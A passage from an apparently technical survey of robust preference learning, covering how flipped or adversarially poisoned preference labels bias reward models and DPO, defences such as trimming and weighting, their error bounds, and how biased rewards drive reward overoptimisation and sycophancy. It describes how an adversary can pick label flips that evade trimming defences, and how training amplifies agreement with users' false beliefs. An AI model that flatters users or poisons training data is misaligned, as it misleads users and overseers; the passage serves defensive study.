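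RW-DPO can identify flips accurately when preferences are clear. In Luo and colleagues' simulations of flips on clear pairs, it flagged 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were correct. In a language model experiment with random flips, at most half of its flags were correct.

### When the fitted reward hides the flips

R3M, FA-DPO and RW-DPO use the fitted reward to flag labels that look wrong. If content-dependent flips have biased that reward, these methods can miss the flipped labels and flag correct ones instead.

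In the two-feature example, 40% of labels flip when the better answer is shorter and none flip when it is longer, which biases the logistic fit towards length. When the better answer is shorter, its fitted reward is only 0.32 higher, so no label looks suspicious even though 40% are flipped. When the better answer is longer, its fitted reward is 2.20 higher, so the 10% of votes against it look suspicious even though none were flipped.

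Each of those votes correctly records a sincere choice. If a method reverses them, the better answer wins every comparison in which it is longer. The fitted reward then puts even more weight on length, as it did when rDPO corrected for the mean flip rate. The corrected labels also agree more closely with the fitted reward, so a developer might think the cleaning had worked.

RW-DPO can miss almost all the flips, even if a fifth of the pairs are flipped. In Luo and colleagues' extreme case, described earlier, someone flips every label on which a chosen wrong direction and the true one disagree. With two features, these pairs fill a wedge on each side of the origin, between the lines where the two rewards are zero. DPO learns the wrong direction, and because few labels contradict it, RW-DPO stays close to where it started.

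No other method could reliably do better using these labels alone, because annotators who sincerely preferred the wrong direction would produce almost the same dataset.

Milder content-dependent flips cause a similar problem. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with skewed features, RW-DPO reduced the average angle between the learned and true weights only slightly, from 0.591 to 0.566 radians, while fitting to the correct labels gave an angle of 0.153.

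### Information from outside the labels

A small set of trusted labels can settle the question if it covers the right pairs. In the two-feature example, true preferences favour a better but shorter answer 90% of the time, while the turned reward predicts 58%. With 40 trusted labels on such pairs, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, a quarter of the 32-point difference. The trusted labels must come from a source that doesn't share the original error, such as experts with enough time to check both answers, because more labels from annotators who favour length would only confirm the turned reward.

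Qu and colleagues propose using trusted labels to reweight the noisy ones. An inner step trains the policy on weighted noisy labels, and an outer step adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy best fits the trusted labels. They prove that the best weights restore the reward gaps that clean labels would give. The proof assumes unlimited data and a policy that can set each gap freely. It also requires every kind of pair to have a chance of appearing in the trusted set, whichever answer the annotator preferred. If the trusted set contained no short but better answers, it couldn't correct a bias towards length.

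Because trusted labels are expensive, Qu and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't need them. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, then chooses weights that keep the policy's predicted preference the same for both wordings. This can discourage unstable predictions, but it can't detect a stable preference for long answers, because rewording the prompt doesn't change the answers' lengths.

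Test questions with obvious answers, meaning those on which everyone paying full attention would agree, can measure the plateau directly. The share of wrong labels is the flip rate on those questions. With 200 questions and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. But if annotators make mistakes mainly on long answers, short and easy test questions will underestimate the rate. The questions need to include the suspected cause of the flips, for example by pairing a long answer with a short one that is clearly better.

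## Which error bounds hold for methods built to resist adversarial flips?

An adversary who knows how a developer searches for flipped labels can choose flips that the search will miss. Some methods therefore have a guaranteed error bound that holds for every set of flips within a budget α. More data can't bring this bound below the floor of order α that applies to every method. The guarantees differ in how close they come to that floor and in what the developer has to know.

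### Trimming the labels that fit worst

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary who can change everything about a share α of the comparisons, including the features of the answers. If the method has no defense, changing the features of a single pair can be enough to do serious damage. The label-feature covariance c is an average, so one pair with a large enough feature difference can move it as far as the adversary likes.

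Their method first appeared in 2024, and they revised the paper in July 2026. It covers comparisons between sequences of H actions, where a single chatbot answer is the case H = 1. The developer supplies α, and the method works as follows:

1. Split the comparisons at random into three parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate Σ, the covariance matrix of the feature differences, with a technique that tolerates corrupted points.
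3. Multiply every feature difference in the second part by Σ^(−1/2). This step, called whitening, gives the differences about the same variance in every direction, so a filter can then remove outliers.
4. Starting from weights of zero, keep the 1 − α share of comparisons that the current weights make most probable, refit the logistic regression to those, and repeat until the likelihood improves by less than α².
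5. Give the fitted reward to a corruption-resistant planning algorithm, which uses the third part of the data to choose a policy.

Step 4 limits the damage from flips because it drops as many labels as the adversary could have flipped. For every flipped label it keeps, it has dropped an unflipped one that contradicted the fitted reward at least as strongly.

The alternation may stop before it finds the best combination of subset and weights, which is hard to find in general. Mandal and colleagues prove that it reaches a point where moving towards the true weights would improve the fit only slowly, and that this is enough for their bounds to hold.

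Trimming also removes sincere votes. Suppose a developer trims 10% of the labels in the two-feature example when none have flipped. After the first refit, the worst-fitting tenth consists of the votes for the worse answer. Without them, the quality weight grows until it reaches the method's limit on the length of the weight vector.

If an adversary can flip 20% of the labels, trimming can't repair the attack described earlier, in which the adversary flips votes for better but shorter answers until quality and length predict the recorded votes equally well. This is because annotators who cared only about length would have produced the same records if an adversary had flipped 20% of their labels the other way.

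### Three policy bounds and their coverage conditions

Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on how much reward the final policy loses compared with a target policy. Each bound has its own condition on coverage, but all three assume that rewards and the effects of actions are linear in d features, and that the dataset is large enough for corruption to dominate sampling error.

Under uniform coverage, the compared sequences vary in every feature direction, with a variance of at least ξL, where L is the length of the longest feature vector. The loss is then at most of order

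(H³ + √(Hd)) / ξ × α × exp(2L + √log(1/(2δα))),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The paper's summary describes this as nearly proportional to α, which is correct for very small α. But with H = 1, L = 1, a 1% budget and 95% confidence, the exponential factor is about 100, which cancels the benefit of the small budget.

The second condition is weaker because the compared answers need to vary only in the directions where the target policy differs from them. The relative condition number κ measures how well they cover those directions. The loss is then of order α^(1/4), with everything else fixed. At a budget of 1%, α^(1/4) is 0.32.

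The third condition also limits another measure of coverage. The target policy's average feature vector must equal the covariance matrix of the summed features times some vector whose squared length is below a limit ν. The loss is then of order √α, which is 0.10 at the same budget.

The last two bounds differ because of how the method searches for a policy. Without uniform coverage, the data leave a set of rewards plausible, and the method searches for the policy with the best value under the least favourable of them, an approach called pessimism. This search depends on how the best achievable value changes as the reward changes. Under the second condition, the planning algorithm returns only a value, so the method has to estimate the change from differences between inaccurate values. Under the third, the algorithm also returns the average features of its policy, which give the change directly.

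The second version also takes an enormous amount of computation. When H = 1, it calls the planning algorithm on the order of d⁵/α³ times, and d⁵/α³ is 10¹¹ with ten features and a 1% budget.

### Does the revision repair the proof?

Zhou and colleagues objected that the uniform-coverage theorem lacked a factor of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function σ over the allowed reward gaps. The proof needed a lower bound on the curvature of the logistic loss, because when the loss is nearly flat, a small change in the labels can change the weights a lot. It used ¼, which is the largest slope σ can have and therefore an upper bound. The correct lower bound is γ, which falls roughly as e^(−G) as the largest gap G grows.

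The theorem in the July 2026 revision contains the factor exp(2L + √log(1/(2δα))), which is the kind of factor needed to answer the objection, but the statement alone doesn't show that this factor is large enough. The largest reward gap depends on the lengths of both the weights and the features, and the method allows weights as long as √(Hd). With H = 1, L = 1 and 100 features, gaps can reach 20, which makes 1/γ about 5 × 10⁸. The corresponding part of the revised bound, exp(2L), is 7.4. A sharper proof might justify the smaller factor, since most pairs have gaps well below the maximum, or the unspecified constant in the theorem might depend on the weights.

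The theorems behind the other two policy bounds include 1/γ. The final version of the third bound omits 1/γ, although the theorem that implies the bound and the paper's summary table both include it.

### An undefended fit can have a comparable guarantee

Zhou and colleagues study a weaker adversary, who sees all the data but can change only labels. They reduce both linear reward models and DPO with log-linear policies to logistic regression on the feature differences, so one bound on the estimated weights applies to both.

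The estimator minimises the rDPO loss over weight vectors of limited length. If the developer has added no privacy noise, this is ordinary logistic regression with that length limit. The estimator does no trimming, and the developer can compute it without knowing α.

Suppose randomized response flips labels at a known rate ρ, and an adversary changed a share α of the labels beforehand. For features and feature differences of length at most 1, the error of the estimated weights in the weighted measure is then at most of order

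√α/γ + √(d/n) / (γ(1 − 2ρ)) + B√λ,

where B is the length limit and λ is a small constant that they add to the variance in every direction. The developer can choose λ of order d/(B²γ²n), up to a logarithm, which makes the last term no larger than √(d/n)/γ, again up to a logarithm. The last two terms then vanish as the number of pairs n grows, and √α/γ remains.

With uniform coverage, where the feature differences have a variance of at least ξ in every direction, the error in ordinary length is at most of order

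α/(γξ) + 1 / (γξ(1 − 2ρ)√n).

Again, only the first term remains with unlimited data. Both bounds follow from the earlier argument for undefended logistic regression, with an added random error from sampling and privacy noise that averages out.

Multiplying both bounds by coverage factors gives bounds for the policy. When coverage is measured by the relative condition number, the remaining loss is of order √α, whereas Mandal and colleagues prove a bound of order α^(1/4) against their stronger adversary. Zhou and colleagues also use pessimism, and the set of plausible rewards must be wide enough to allow for the flips, so a developer who wants this policy guarantee does need an upper limit on α.

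Zhou and colleagues also compare their uniform-coverage rate, α, with the rate α log(1/α) that Awasthi and colleagues proved for a trimmed likelihood, and conclude that plain logistic regression does better. But the constant ξ in their bound depends on the number of features, d. If feature differences have length at most 1, ξ is at most 1/d. Rescaling the features to have a variance of 1 makes their bound at least α√d/γ, while the trimmed rate has no factor of √d when the features have light tails. Ignoring constants, when α is 1%, √d is smaller than log(1/α) only with 21 features or fewer.

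Trimming helps less against label flips alone than it might appear to, because the earlier calculation for light-tailed features showed that an undefended covariance-based estimate shifts only by order α√log(1/α). Whitening and filtering matter most when the adversary can also change the features, because an undefended regression estimate can then shift without bound.

### Flips before and after privacy noise

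Labels can contain both privacy noise and adversarial flips, and the damage depends on which came first. An annotator who lies before the software randomises the answer corrupts the label first. Someone who edits the collected records, or an annotator who bypasses the randomising software, corrupts it afterwards.

Let e be the amount by which the adversary's flips move the label-feature covariance c. If the flips come first, c becomes c + e. Privacy flips at rate ρ multiply this by 1 − 2ρ on average, and the developer's correction divides by the same factor:

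(1 − 2ρ)(c + e) / (1 − 2ρ) = c + e.

If the privacy noise comes first, the adversary adds e to a covariance that has already shrunk, and the correction magnifies it:

[(1 − 2ρ)c + e] / (1 − 2ρ) = c + e/(1 − 2ρ).

In the two-feature example, suppose ρ is 25% and the adversary flips 5% of the labels. Each of these labels originally recorded a win for a better but shorter answer, so e is (−0.10, +0.10).

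| Order | After the first step | After the second step | After the correction | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, then privacy noise | (0.70, 0.10) | (0.35, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.10) | 8° |
| Privacy noise, then adversary | (0.40, 0) | (0.30, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.20) | 18° |

Stronger privacy makes the difference larger. The magnification 1/(1 − 2ρ) is 2 at a privacy flip rate of 25%, 5 at 40% and 20 at 47.5%.

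The theorem that Zhou and colleagues call a separation result has the same form. When corruption follows the privacy noise, the terms √α/γ and α/(γξ) are each multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ). The sampling terms don't depend on the order of corruption and privacy noise. The same estimator works for either order, so the developer can compute it without knowing which came first.

A difference between these upper bounds doesn't prove that one problem is harder. The two-feature example shows that the extra factor does occur with this type of correction, but another method might avoid it. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that no method can avoid it under uniform coverage, and the argument about indistinguishable rewards supports their conjecture. Privacy noise shrinks the difference between two rewards' win rates by the factor 1 − 2ρ, so an adversary who acts after the noise is added can use the same number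 of flips to hide an original difference 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large as it could without the noise.

Without uniform coverage, they suspect that privacy noise increases the error by only the square root of 1/(1 − 2ρ). A rare feature could produce this square root. Suppose a feature appears in a share r of the pairs and annotators are nearly certain about it. Without privacy noise, an adversary can hide whether the feature's weight is positive or negative if r is about α. With privacy noise, the labels generated from a positive and a negative weight differ in only a fraction 1 − 2ρ of those pairs, so the adversary can hide the sign for r as large as α/(1 − 2ρ). The error in the weighted measure grows as √r, so at the largest r it is proportional to √(α/(1 − 2ρ)). For ρ = 25%, this lower bound rises by a factor of 1.4, while the proven upper bound rises by a factor of 2.

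Zhou and colleagues also tested the order with a neural policy, GPT2-large, on their small set of financial choices. They applied rDPO with 10% corruption and compared the trained policy's answers with those of the model before preference training. Averaged over five runs, the win rates were:

| Privacy flip rate | Corruption first | Privacy noise first |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
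| 38% | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The direction agrees with the theory, but the first difference is smaller than the spread between runs. The software also corrupted labels at random, making a tenth of them wrong regardless of any earlier flips. When this step came after the privacy noise, the noise could no longer turn any of those labels back, so more of the final labels were wrong (44% instead of 40% in the second row). The test therefore compares two rates of random flipping and doesn't measure what a deliberate attacker could do.

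### Removing the pairs whose flips would matter most

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai published a defence, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, following their earlier bounds on the number of flips needed to attack DPO. The defence uses the fact that flipping pair i changes the gradient of its DPO loss by βxᵢ, whatever the current weights are. The developer can therefore calculate how much damage each flip could do before training starts. This damage score is β times the length of xᵢ, and it is the same whether or not the label has flipped.

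The paper's method, Trim-K, drops the K pairs with the highest scores without trying to identify which labels are wrong. K must be at least the number of flips. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives the pair ranked r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), so the highest-scoring pairs count least. This version acts like Trim-K when τ is small and like ordinary DPO when τ is large.

The guarantee compares training on the attacked data with ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset. Dropping pairs changes the gradient even when no labels have flipped, and flips among the remaining pairs can change it by at most Ks/(n − K), where s is the highest remaining score. At every step of training, the distance between the two sets of weights is at most the sum of these two changes divided by μ, the smallest curvature of the trimmed loss.

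The bound requires log-linear policies, weights that stay within a fixed distance of the reference model, small enough training steps, and feature differences that still vary in every trained direction after trimming. Because the comparison is with DPO on clean labels, the bound doesn't include the error DPO would make even with those labels.

The bound that a developer can calculate for Trim-K is weaker than the bound for ordinary DPO, which has no defence against flips. With ordinary DPO, K flips change the gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by n. The Trim-K bound includes the same term, as a limit on the effect of dropping clean pairs, and adds Ks/n and Ks/(n − K). Trim-K can have the better guarantee only if dropping the pairs changes the clean gradient much less than this limit, and checking that would require clean labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that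 their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

Trimming can help the adversary. In the two-feature example, every feature difference has the same length, so all scores are equal and the choice of which pairs to drop is arbitrary. If an adversary with a 20% budget knows which fifth of the pairs the developer will drop, it can flip labels only in the remaining pairs, where the flips make up 25% of the labels. A better but shorter answer then wins only 40% of its recorded comparisons. The fitted weights are 0.90 on quality and 1.30 on length, compared with 1.10 on both for the same budget and no defence.

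Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on 160,000 pairs from SHP, with 384 fixed features per pair and 30% of the labels flipped. They measured how far the trained policy was from the one that DPO learns on clean labels, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical. When the attack flipped the pairs with the highest scores, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. But it drops exactly those pairs, so no flips remained in its training data.

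The second attack chose flips to steer the policy towards a particular target, and trimming helped only slightly against it. With both DPO and Trim-K penalized for moving away from the reference weights, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. In tests with smaller budgets, the bias from trimming and the penalty could outweigh the harm from the attack. The developer also has to guess K. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too small, and trimming discards clean data if K is too large.

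### Limiting each comparison when data arrive in sequence

Many systems collect comparisons while they learn, so each new pair can depend on earlier labels. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a standard model of this situation. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, chooses two options and receives a label. An adversary sees the chosen pair and the true label, and can flip at most C labels in total. The learner's regret is the total reward lost on both options compared with always choosing the best one.

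A flip does the most harm when the learner knows little about the direction that the comparison tests. Di and colleagues therefore give uncertain comparisons less weight. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adapt their rule. Let V be a small multiple λ of the identity matrix plus γ times the sum of w x xᵀ over earlier comparisons, where w is the weight of each. The uncertainty of a new comparison is

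u = √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

and its weight in the logistic fit is

w = min(1, χ/u),

where χ is a threshold that the developer chooses. With χ = 0.1, a comparison with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2. The learner fixes the weight before the label arrives, so the adversary's decision about that label can't change it.

A flip changes the fitting gradient by wx. This vector has length wu when measured with V⁻¹, as u is, and wu is at most χ. The length never increases later because the matrix V only grows as data arrive. C flips therefore add at most χC to the error radius, which is the analysis's upper bound on the distance between the estimated and true weights.

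Ignoring logarithms, the regret bound follows in four steps:

1. Sampling error contributes about √(d/γ) to the radius. Setting χ = √(d/γ)/C makes the flips contribute the same amount, so they only double it.
2. The error in a comparison's estimated reward gap is at most the radius times u. Repeated comparisons in one direction reduce u there, which keeps the sum of γwu² over all rounds to about d.
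3. For comparisons with full weight, u² therefore sums to about d/γ, so u itself sums to at most about √(Td/γ). Multiplying by the radius gives d√T/γ.
4. For comparisons with reduced weight, wu² equals χu, so u sums to at most about d/(γχ). Multiplying by the radius gives dC/γ.

The total regret is therefore at most of order

d√T/γ + dC/γ,

which is the bound that Di and colleagues prove. If the adversary flips a constant share α = C/T of the labels, the average loss per round approaches order dα/γ as T grows. This needs no coverage condition, because the learner decides what to compare and can collect more data wherever it is uncertain. For a fixed dataset with feature differences of length at most 1, the corresponding term α/(γξ) is at least dα/γ, and it is that small only when the data cover every direction equally.

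Up to about √T flips cost no more than ordinary sampling error. With a million comparisons, that is a thousand flips.

Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound and conclude that their result is nearly optimal both with and without flips. An example shows why the number of features multiplies C. Suppose one of d options is better than the others, and the adversary hides the evidence for it until the flips run out. To guard against C flips, a learner must try every option on the order of C times. Nearly all of those trials use inferior options, so they add about dC to the regret.

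The adversary can hide the evidence with so few flips only if it sees which options the learner has chosen. Di and colleagues list a 2022 result by Saha and Gaillard for a fixed set of options and an adversary who must act before the learner chooses. In that setting, the flips add only about C to the learner's regret, regardless of the number of options.

For the logistic function, a second algorithm improves the first term of the regret. It uses the slope at each comparison's own reward gap in place of the smallest slope γ, and the bound becomes

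dB^1.5 √T + dBC/γ,

where B limits the length of the weights. With features of length at most 1 and B = 2, reward gaps can reach 4, so 1/γ is 57, while B^1.5 is only 2.8. The term for flips keeps its factor of 1/γ.

The learner needs to know C to set χ. When C is unknown, Di and colleagues run the algorithm with an assumed number of flips, and they prove that the result is still optimal against an adversary who sees each choice and label before acting. Assuming a high number slows learning even when no labels flip, because the algorithm gives uncertain comparisons less weight.

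### Flips cost more when the worst outcomes matter

Ni and Lai apply the same weights to a learner that cares about bad outcomes. Its goal is to maximise the average reward over the worst share s of outcomes, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. In each of T episodes, the learner carries out a sequence of actions, and an annotator compares it with a fixed reference sequence. When the learner knows how actions affect outcomes, the regret is at most of order

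(d/γ)√(T/s) + dC/(γs).

With s = 1, this is the bound of Di and colleagues. For the worst fifth of outcomes (s = 1/5), the sampling term grows by a factor of 2.2 and the term for flips by a factor of 5. The flip term grows this much because each outcome in the worst fifth counts five times as much as in an ordinary average, and in the worst case all of the error from flips falls on those outcomes. Sampling error is less concentrated, so its term grows only with the square root of the mean squared outcome weight. The weights average 1 and never exceed 1/s, so their mean square is at most 1/s.

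If the learner also has to discover how actions affect outcomes, the bound has another term that doesn't depend on the number of flips. In both cases, Ni and Lai assume that the learner can find the exact best plan for any set of plausible rewards, which is difficult outside small problems. Their two theorems give only upper bounds, so they don't show that the factor 1/s is unavoidable.

Ni and Lai simulated a small problem with two reward features, 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and s = 0.2. Across four kinds of attack, the weighted method's average regret ranged from 2,603 to 2,700. The average regret was 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for the same number of flips but gave every comparison full weight.

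A third version ignored flips, and in some settings it lost less reward than either protected version. Protecting against the worst case can therefore reduce reward more over a few thousand episodes than the attack itself does. However, the unprotected version's uncertainty estimate was wrong. With 80 flips and known effects of actions, the true weights fell outside its set of plausible weights in all ten trials.

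### The bounds side by side

The table gives bounds up to constants and logarithmic factors. The results for Mandal and colleagues are for single answers (H = 1), and E is the exponential factor in their first bound. The rows bound different quantities, so a smaller power of α doesn't by itself mean a method is better. The results for Zhou and colleagues are for flips that occur before the privacy noise is added. If the flips occur afterwards, the error that remains with unlimited data is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ).

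| Method | What the adversary can change | What the developer must know | Condition on features or coverage | Bound | Error left with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, first bound | Features and labels of a share α | α | Variation in every direction | Policy loss: E√d α/ξ | E√d α/ξ |
| Second bound | Same | α | Finite κ | Policy loss: d√(κα)/γ + d^(3/4)(κα)^(1/4) | Order α^(1/4) |
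| Third bound | Same | α | Finite κ and ν | Policy loss: νd^(3/2)√α + d^(1/4)√(κα)/γ | Order √α |
| Zhou and colleagues, general | A share α of labels | ρ and a limit on the weights | Bounded features | Weight error, weighted measure: √α/γ + √(d/n)/(γ(1 − 2ρ)) | √α/γ |
| Uniform coverage | Same | Same | Variance of at least ξ in every direction | Weight error, ordinary length: α/(γξ) + 1/(γξ(1 − 2ρ)√n) | α/(γξ) |
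| Yang and colleagues, Trim-K | At most K = αn labels | An upper limit on K | Variation in every trained direction after trimming; weights near the reference | Distance from DPO on clean labels: αβ/μ | αβ/μ |
| Di and colleagues | C of T labels, after seeing each pair and label | C and γ | Bounded features; the learner chooses the pairs | Total regret: d√T/γ + dC/γ | dα/γ per round, with α = C/T |
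| Ni and Lai, known effects of actions | Same | C and γ | Bounded features; exact planning | Total regret on the worst share s: (d/γ)√(T/s) + dC/(γs) | dα/(γs) per episode |

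## How does a biased reward estimate change the trained policy?

A reward model affects users only through the policy that a developer trains on it. Training usually looks for the policy with the highest average learned reward, minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. For each prompt, the best policy gives answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of that answer, r(y) is its learned reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their learned rewards.

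### Shrinkage acts like a stronger penalty

Suppose flips shrink every reward to k times its true size, with k between 0 and 1. The exponent becomes kr/β, which equals r/(β/k), so the trained policy is exactly the one that the true reward would give with the larger penalty β/k.

In the two-feature example, 20% uniform flips cut the quality weight from 2.20 to 1.05, so k is 0.48. Suppose the starting model writes the better of two answers half the time, and β is 1. After training, it writes the better answer 90% of the time with the true reward and 74% of the time with the shrunken reward. Lowering β to 0.48 with the shrunken reward restores the 90% rate.

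*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the policy's divergence from its start never falls as 1/β rises. Shrinking the reward by a factor k has the same effect as lowering 1/β, so it never moves the policy further from its start. A developer who adjusts β until the policy reaches a chosen divergence therefore unknowingly cancels k.

The scale of the reward has little or no effect on some methods. Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest reward, so shrinking every reward by a factor of k doesn't change which answer it returns. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the formula that *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives,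 k cancels except for the effect of a small constant in the denominator.

The β/k rule doesn't apply to GRPO, whose policies don't have the exponential form above. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) explains that the penalty has less effect when the policy concentrates on one answer, because the rewards in a group then vary less.

The β/k rule also works only if k is the same for every reward gap. In the dataset of friendliness and accuracy pairs, flipping 20% of the labels left 57% of the friendliness weight but only 29% of the accuracy weight. If the developer lowers β enough to restore the effect of accuracy, friendliness counts for nearly twice as much as it should.

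### More optimisation makes a turned estimate worse

In the earlier example, content-dependent flips changed the logistic weights from (2.20, 0) to (1.26, 0.94). The learned reward was then 0.61 higher for an answer that was one unit worse but two units longer than another. Suppose the starting model writes these two answers equally often. The table shows the worse answer's share after training.

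| Penalty β | True reward | Shrunken reward (20% uniform flips) | Turned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 37% | 58% |
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 11% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.5% | 96% |

Lowering β makes up for shrinkage, but with the turned reward it produces more of the worse answer.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the angle between the learned and true rewards to explain a similar failure. It represents each policy as a point in a bounded region, and training moves that point in the direction that raises the learned reward. In a worked example, if the angle is large enough, the true reward begins to fall when the point reaches the region's border and has to change direction.

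Results from GRPO suggest that errors in real preference labels do more than change the scale of the learned reward. *CleanRM* (2026) trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF with and without corrections for label noise, then used them to train Qwen3-8B. The trained model's safety score on HarmBench was 0.665 without a correction and 0.727 with one called SelectiveRM. GRPO cancels any uniform change in reward scale, so rescaling alone can't explain the gain.

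### How much reward can the policy lose?

Zhou and colleagues turn an error in the weights into a limit on lost reward. Their Proposition 4.2 assumes a linear reward and feature vectors of length at most 1. A greedy policy always gives the answer with the highest learned reward, with no penalty for leaving the starting model. Compared with the best policy, its loss in average true reward is at most

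2‖θ̂ − θ*‖,

where θ̂ is the estimate. The estimate can undervalue the best policy by at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ and overvalue the greedy policy by at most the same amount. The greedy policy has the higher estimated reward, so its true reward can fall short by at most the sum of the two errors.

The bound also grows with shrinkage that does no harm. In the two-feature example, suppose quality and length are scored as +½ or −½, so that differences between answers are still ±1. With 20% uniform flips, the error is 2.20 − 1.05 = 1.15 and the bound is 2.30, which is more than the largest possible difference in true reward between two answers, 2.20. The actual loss is zero because the shrunken weights pick the same answers as the true weights.

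A simple change removes this charge. Multiplying θ̂ by any positive number leaves the greedy policy the same, so the bound also holds for whichever multiple of θ̂ lies closest to θ*. For angles up to 90 degrees, this gives

loss ≤ 2‖θ*‖ sin(angle between θ̂ and θ*).

The bound on the loss is now zero for an estimate with the right direction, whatever its length. If the estimate is 5 degrees off, the loss is at most 0.17 times the length of θ*.

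### Coverage and pessimism

Even a small average error can do serious harm if the policy moves in a direction with poor coverage, meaning one that the comparisons hardly tested. In the earlier safety example, only 1% of pairs differed in safety, so a root-mean-square error of 0.2 in the reward gaps allowed an error as large as 2 in the safety weight. If every pair differs by one unit in quality, the same root-mean-square error allows an error of at most 0.2 in the quality weight.

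Pessimism, covered in the second half of Proposition 4.2, accounts for this difference. It uses a confidence set of all reward weights within a distance Γ of the estimate, measured by the error in reward gaps over the dataset. A candidate policy's score is its lowest advantage over a reference policy under any weights in the set. For example, if Γ = 0.2 and a policy has an estimated advantage of 1, it scores 0.8 when the advantage comes from one more unit of quality, but −1 when it comes from one more unit of safety. In the second case, the reference policy is preferable.

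If the set contains the true weights, the loss compared with any chosen policy is at most

2Γ √(vᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹v),

where v is the chosen policy's average features minus the reference policy's, Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the dataset, and λ is a small constant. With variances of 1 for quality and 0.01 for safety, the square root is about 1 for a unit of quality and 10 for a unit of safety.

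The reference policy matters because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides no information about the first feature, which they share, so without a reference the bound can become arbitrarily large, even though the choice between them depends only on the second feature. Subtracting one answer's features from the other's removes the problem because the shared feature cancels.

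The same paper proves that the greedy policy can fail however much data the developer collects. In one problem with four possible answers, the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 in reward on average at every sample size above one, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The paper gives this as a reason to penalise departures from the starting model, because the penalty keeps the policy near answers that the data cover.

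The pessimistic bound requires good coverage only for the policy used as the comparison, while the DPO bound from Zhou and colleagues requires it for every policy in the class, because DPO doesn't account for uncertainty about the reward. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that standard DPO can't avoid this requirement.

Content-dependent flips bias the reward estimate even when the data has good coverage. The two-feature dataset covers quality and length equally well, but the flips still change the direction of the estimated weights. The confidence set includes the true weights only if Γ is at least 1.33. At that value, the pessimistic value of one more unit of quality is 1.26 − 1.33 = −0.07, while that of one more unit of both quality and length is 0.32. The pessimistic policy would then accept better answers only if they were also longer.

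### The drift in any behaviour

The exponential formula also predicts how training changes a particular behaviour. Let t = 1/β be the optimisation pressure, and let g(y) measure the behaviour, such as an answer's length. At pressure t, its average is

E_t[g] = E₀[g e^(tr)] / E₀[e^(tr)],

where E₀ is an average over the starting model's answers. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

dE_t[g]/dt = E_t[g r] − E_t[g] E_t[r] = Cov_t(g, r).

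As pressure rises from zero, the behaviour initially changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward under the starting policy. At higher pressures, the rate equals their covariance under the current policy.

Suppose the reward has the turned weights (1.26, 0.94), and half of the starting model's answers are one unit longer than the rest, independently of quality. Length then has a variance of ¼, so the share of long answers initially rises at 0.94/4, or about 0.23 per unit of pressure. At a pressure of 0.1, the share goes from 50% to about 52%. At a pressure of 1, this rate gives 73%, close to the exact 72%. With the true reward, or after uniform flips, the length weight is zero and the share stays at 50%.

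If quality and length have a positive covariance in the starting model's answers, meaning that better answers tend to be longer, then training on even the true reward makes answers longer. Longer answers after training therefore don't prove that labels were flipped.

When g is the learned reward, its rate of change equals its variance, so the learned reward never falls. The true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward, so it falls when that covariance is negative. In the earlier choice between a better answer and a much longer one, the covariance starts at −0.34, so the true reward falls from the first step. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same sign condition for a fixed decision rule when optimisation changes the mix of inputs.

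### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the covariance to agreement with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. The exact change in the probability of agreeing is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting probability of agreeing, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(tr) over agreeing and correcting answers. A starting model that almost always corrects the user has a p near zero, so training changes little.

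Agreement rises at low pressure if agreeing answers have a higher average learned reward than correcting ones, but rare answers with very high rewards can reverse this effect at high pressure. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the rest have 10. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.1, so low pressure increases agreement. Above a pressure of about 0.39, the corrections with a reward of 10 gain enough probability to push agreement below its starting level.

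Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the comparisons. Their statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, taken over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. This average equals the gap in average reward if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model can score every answer separately.

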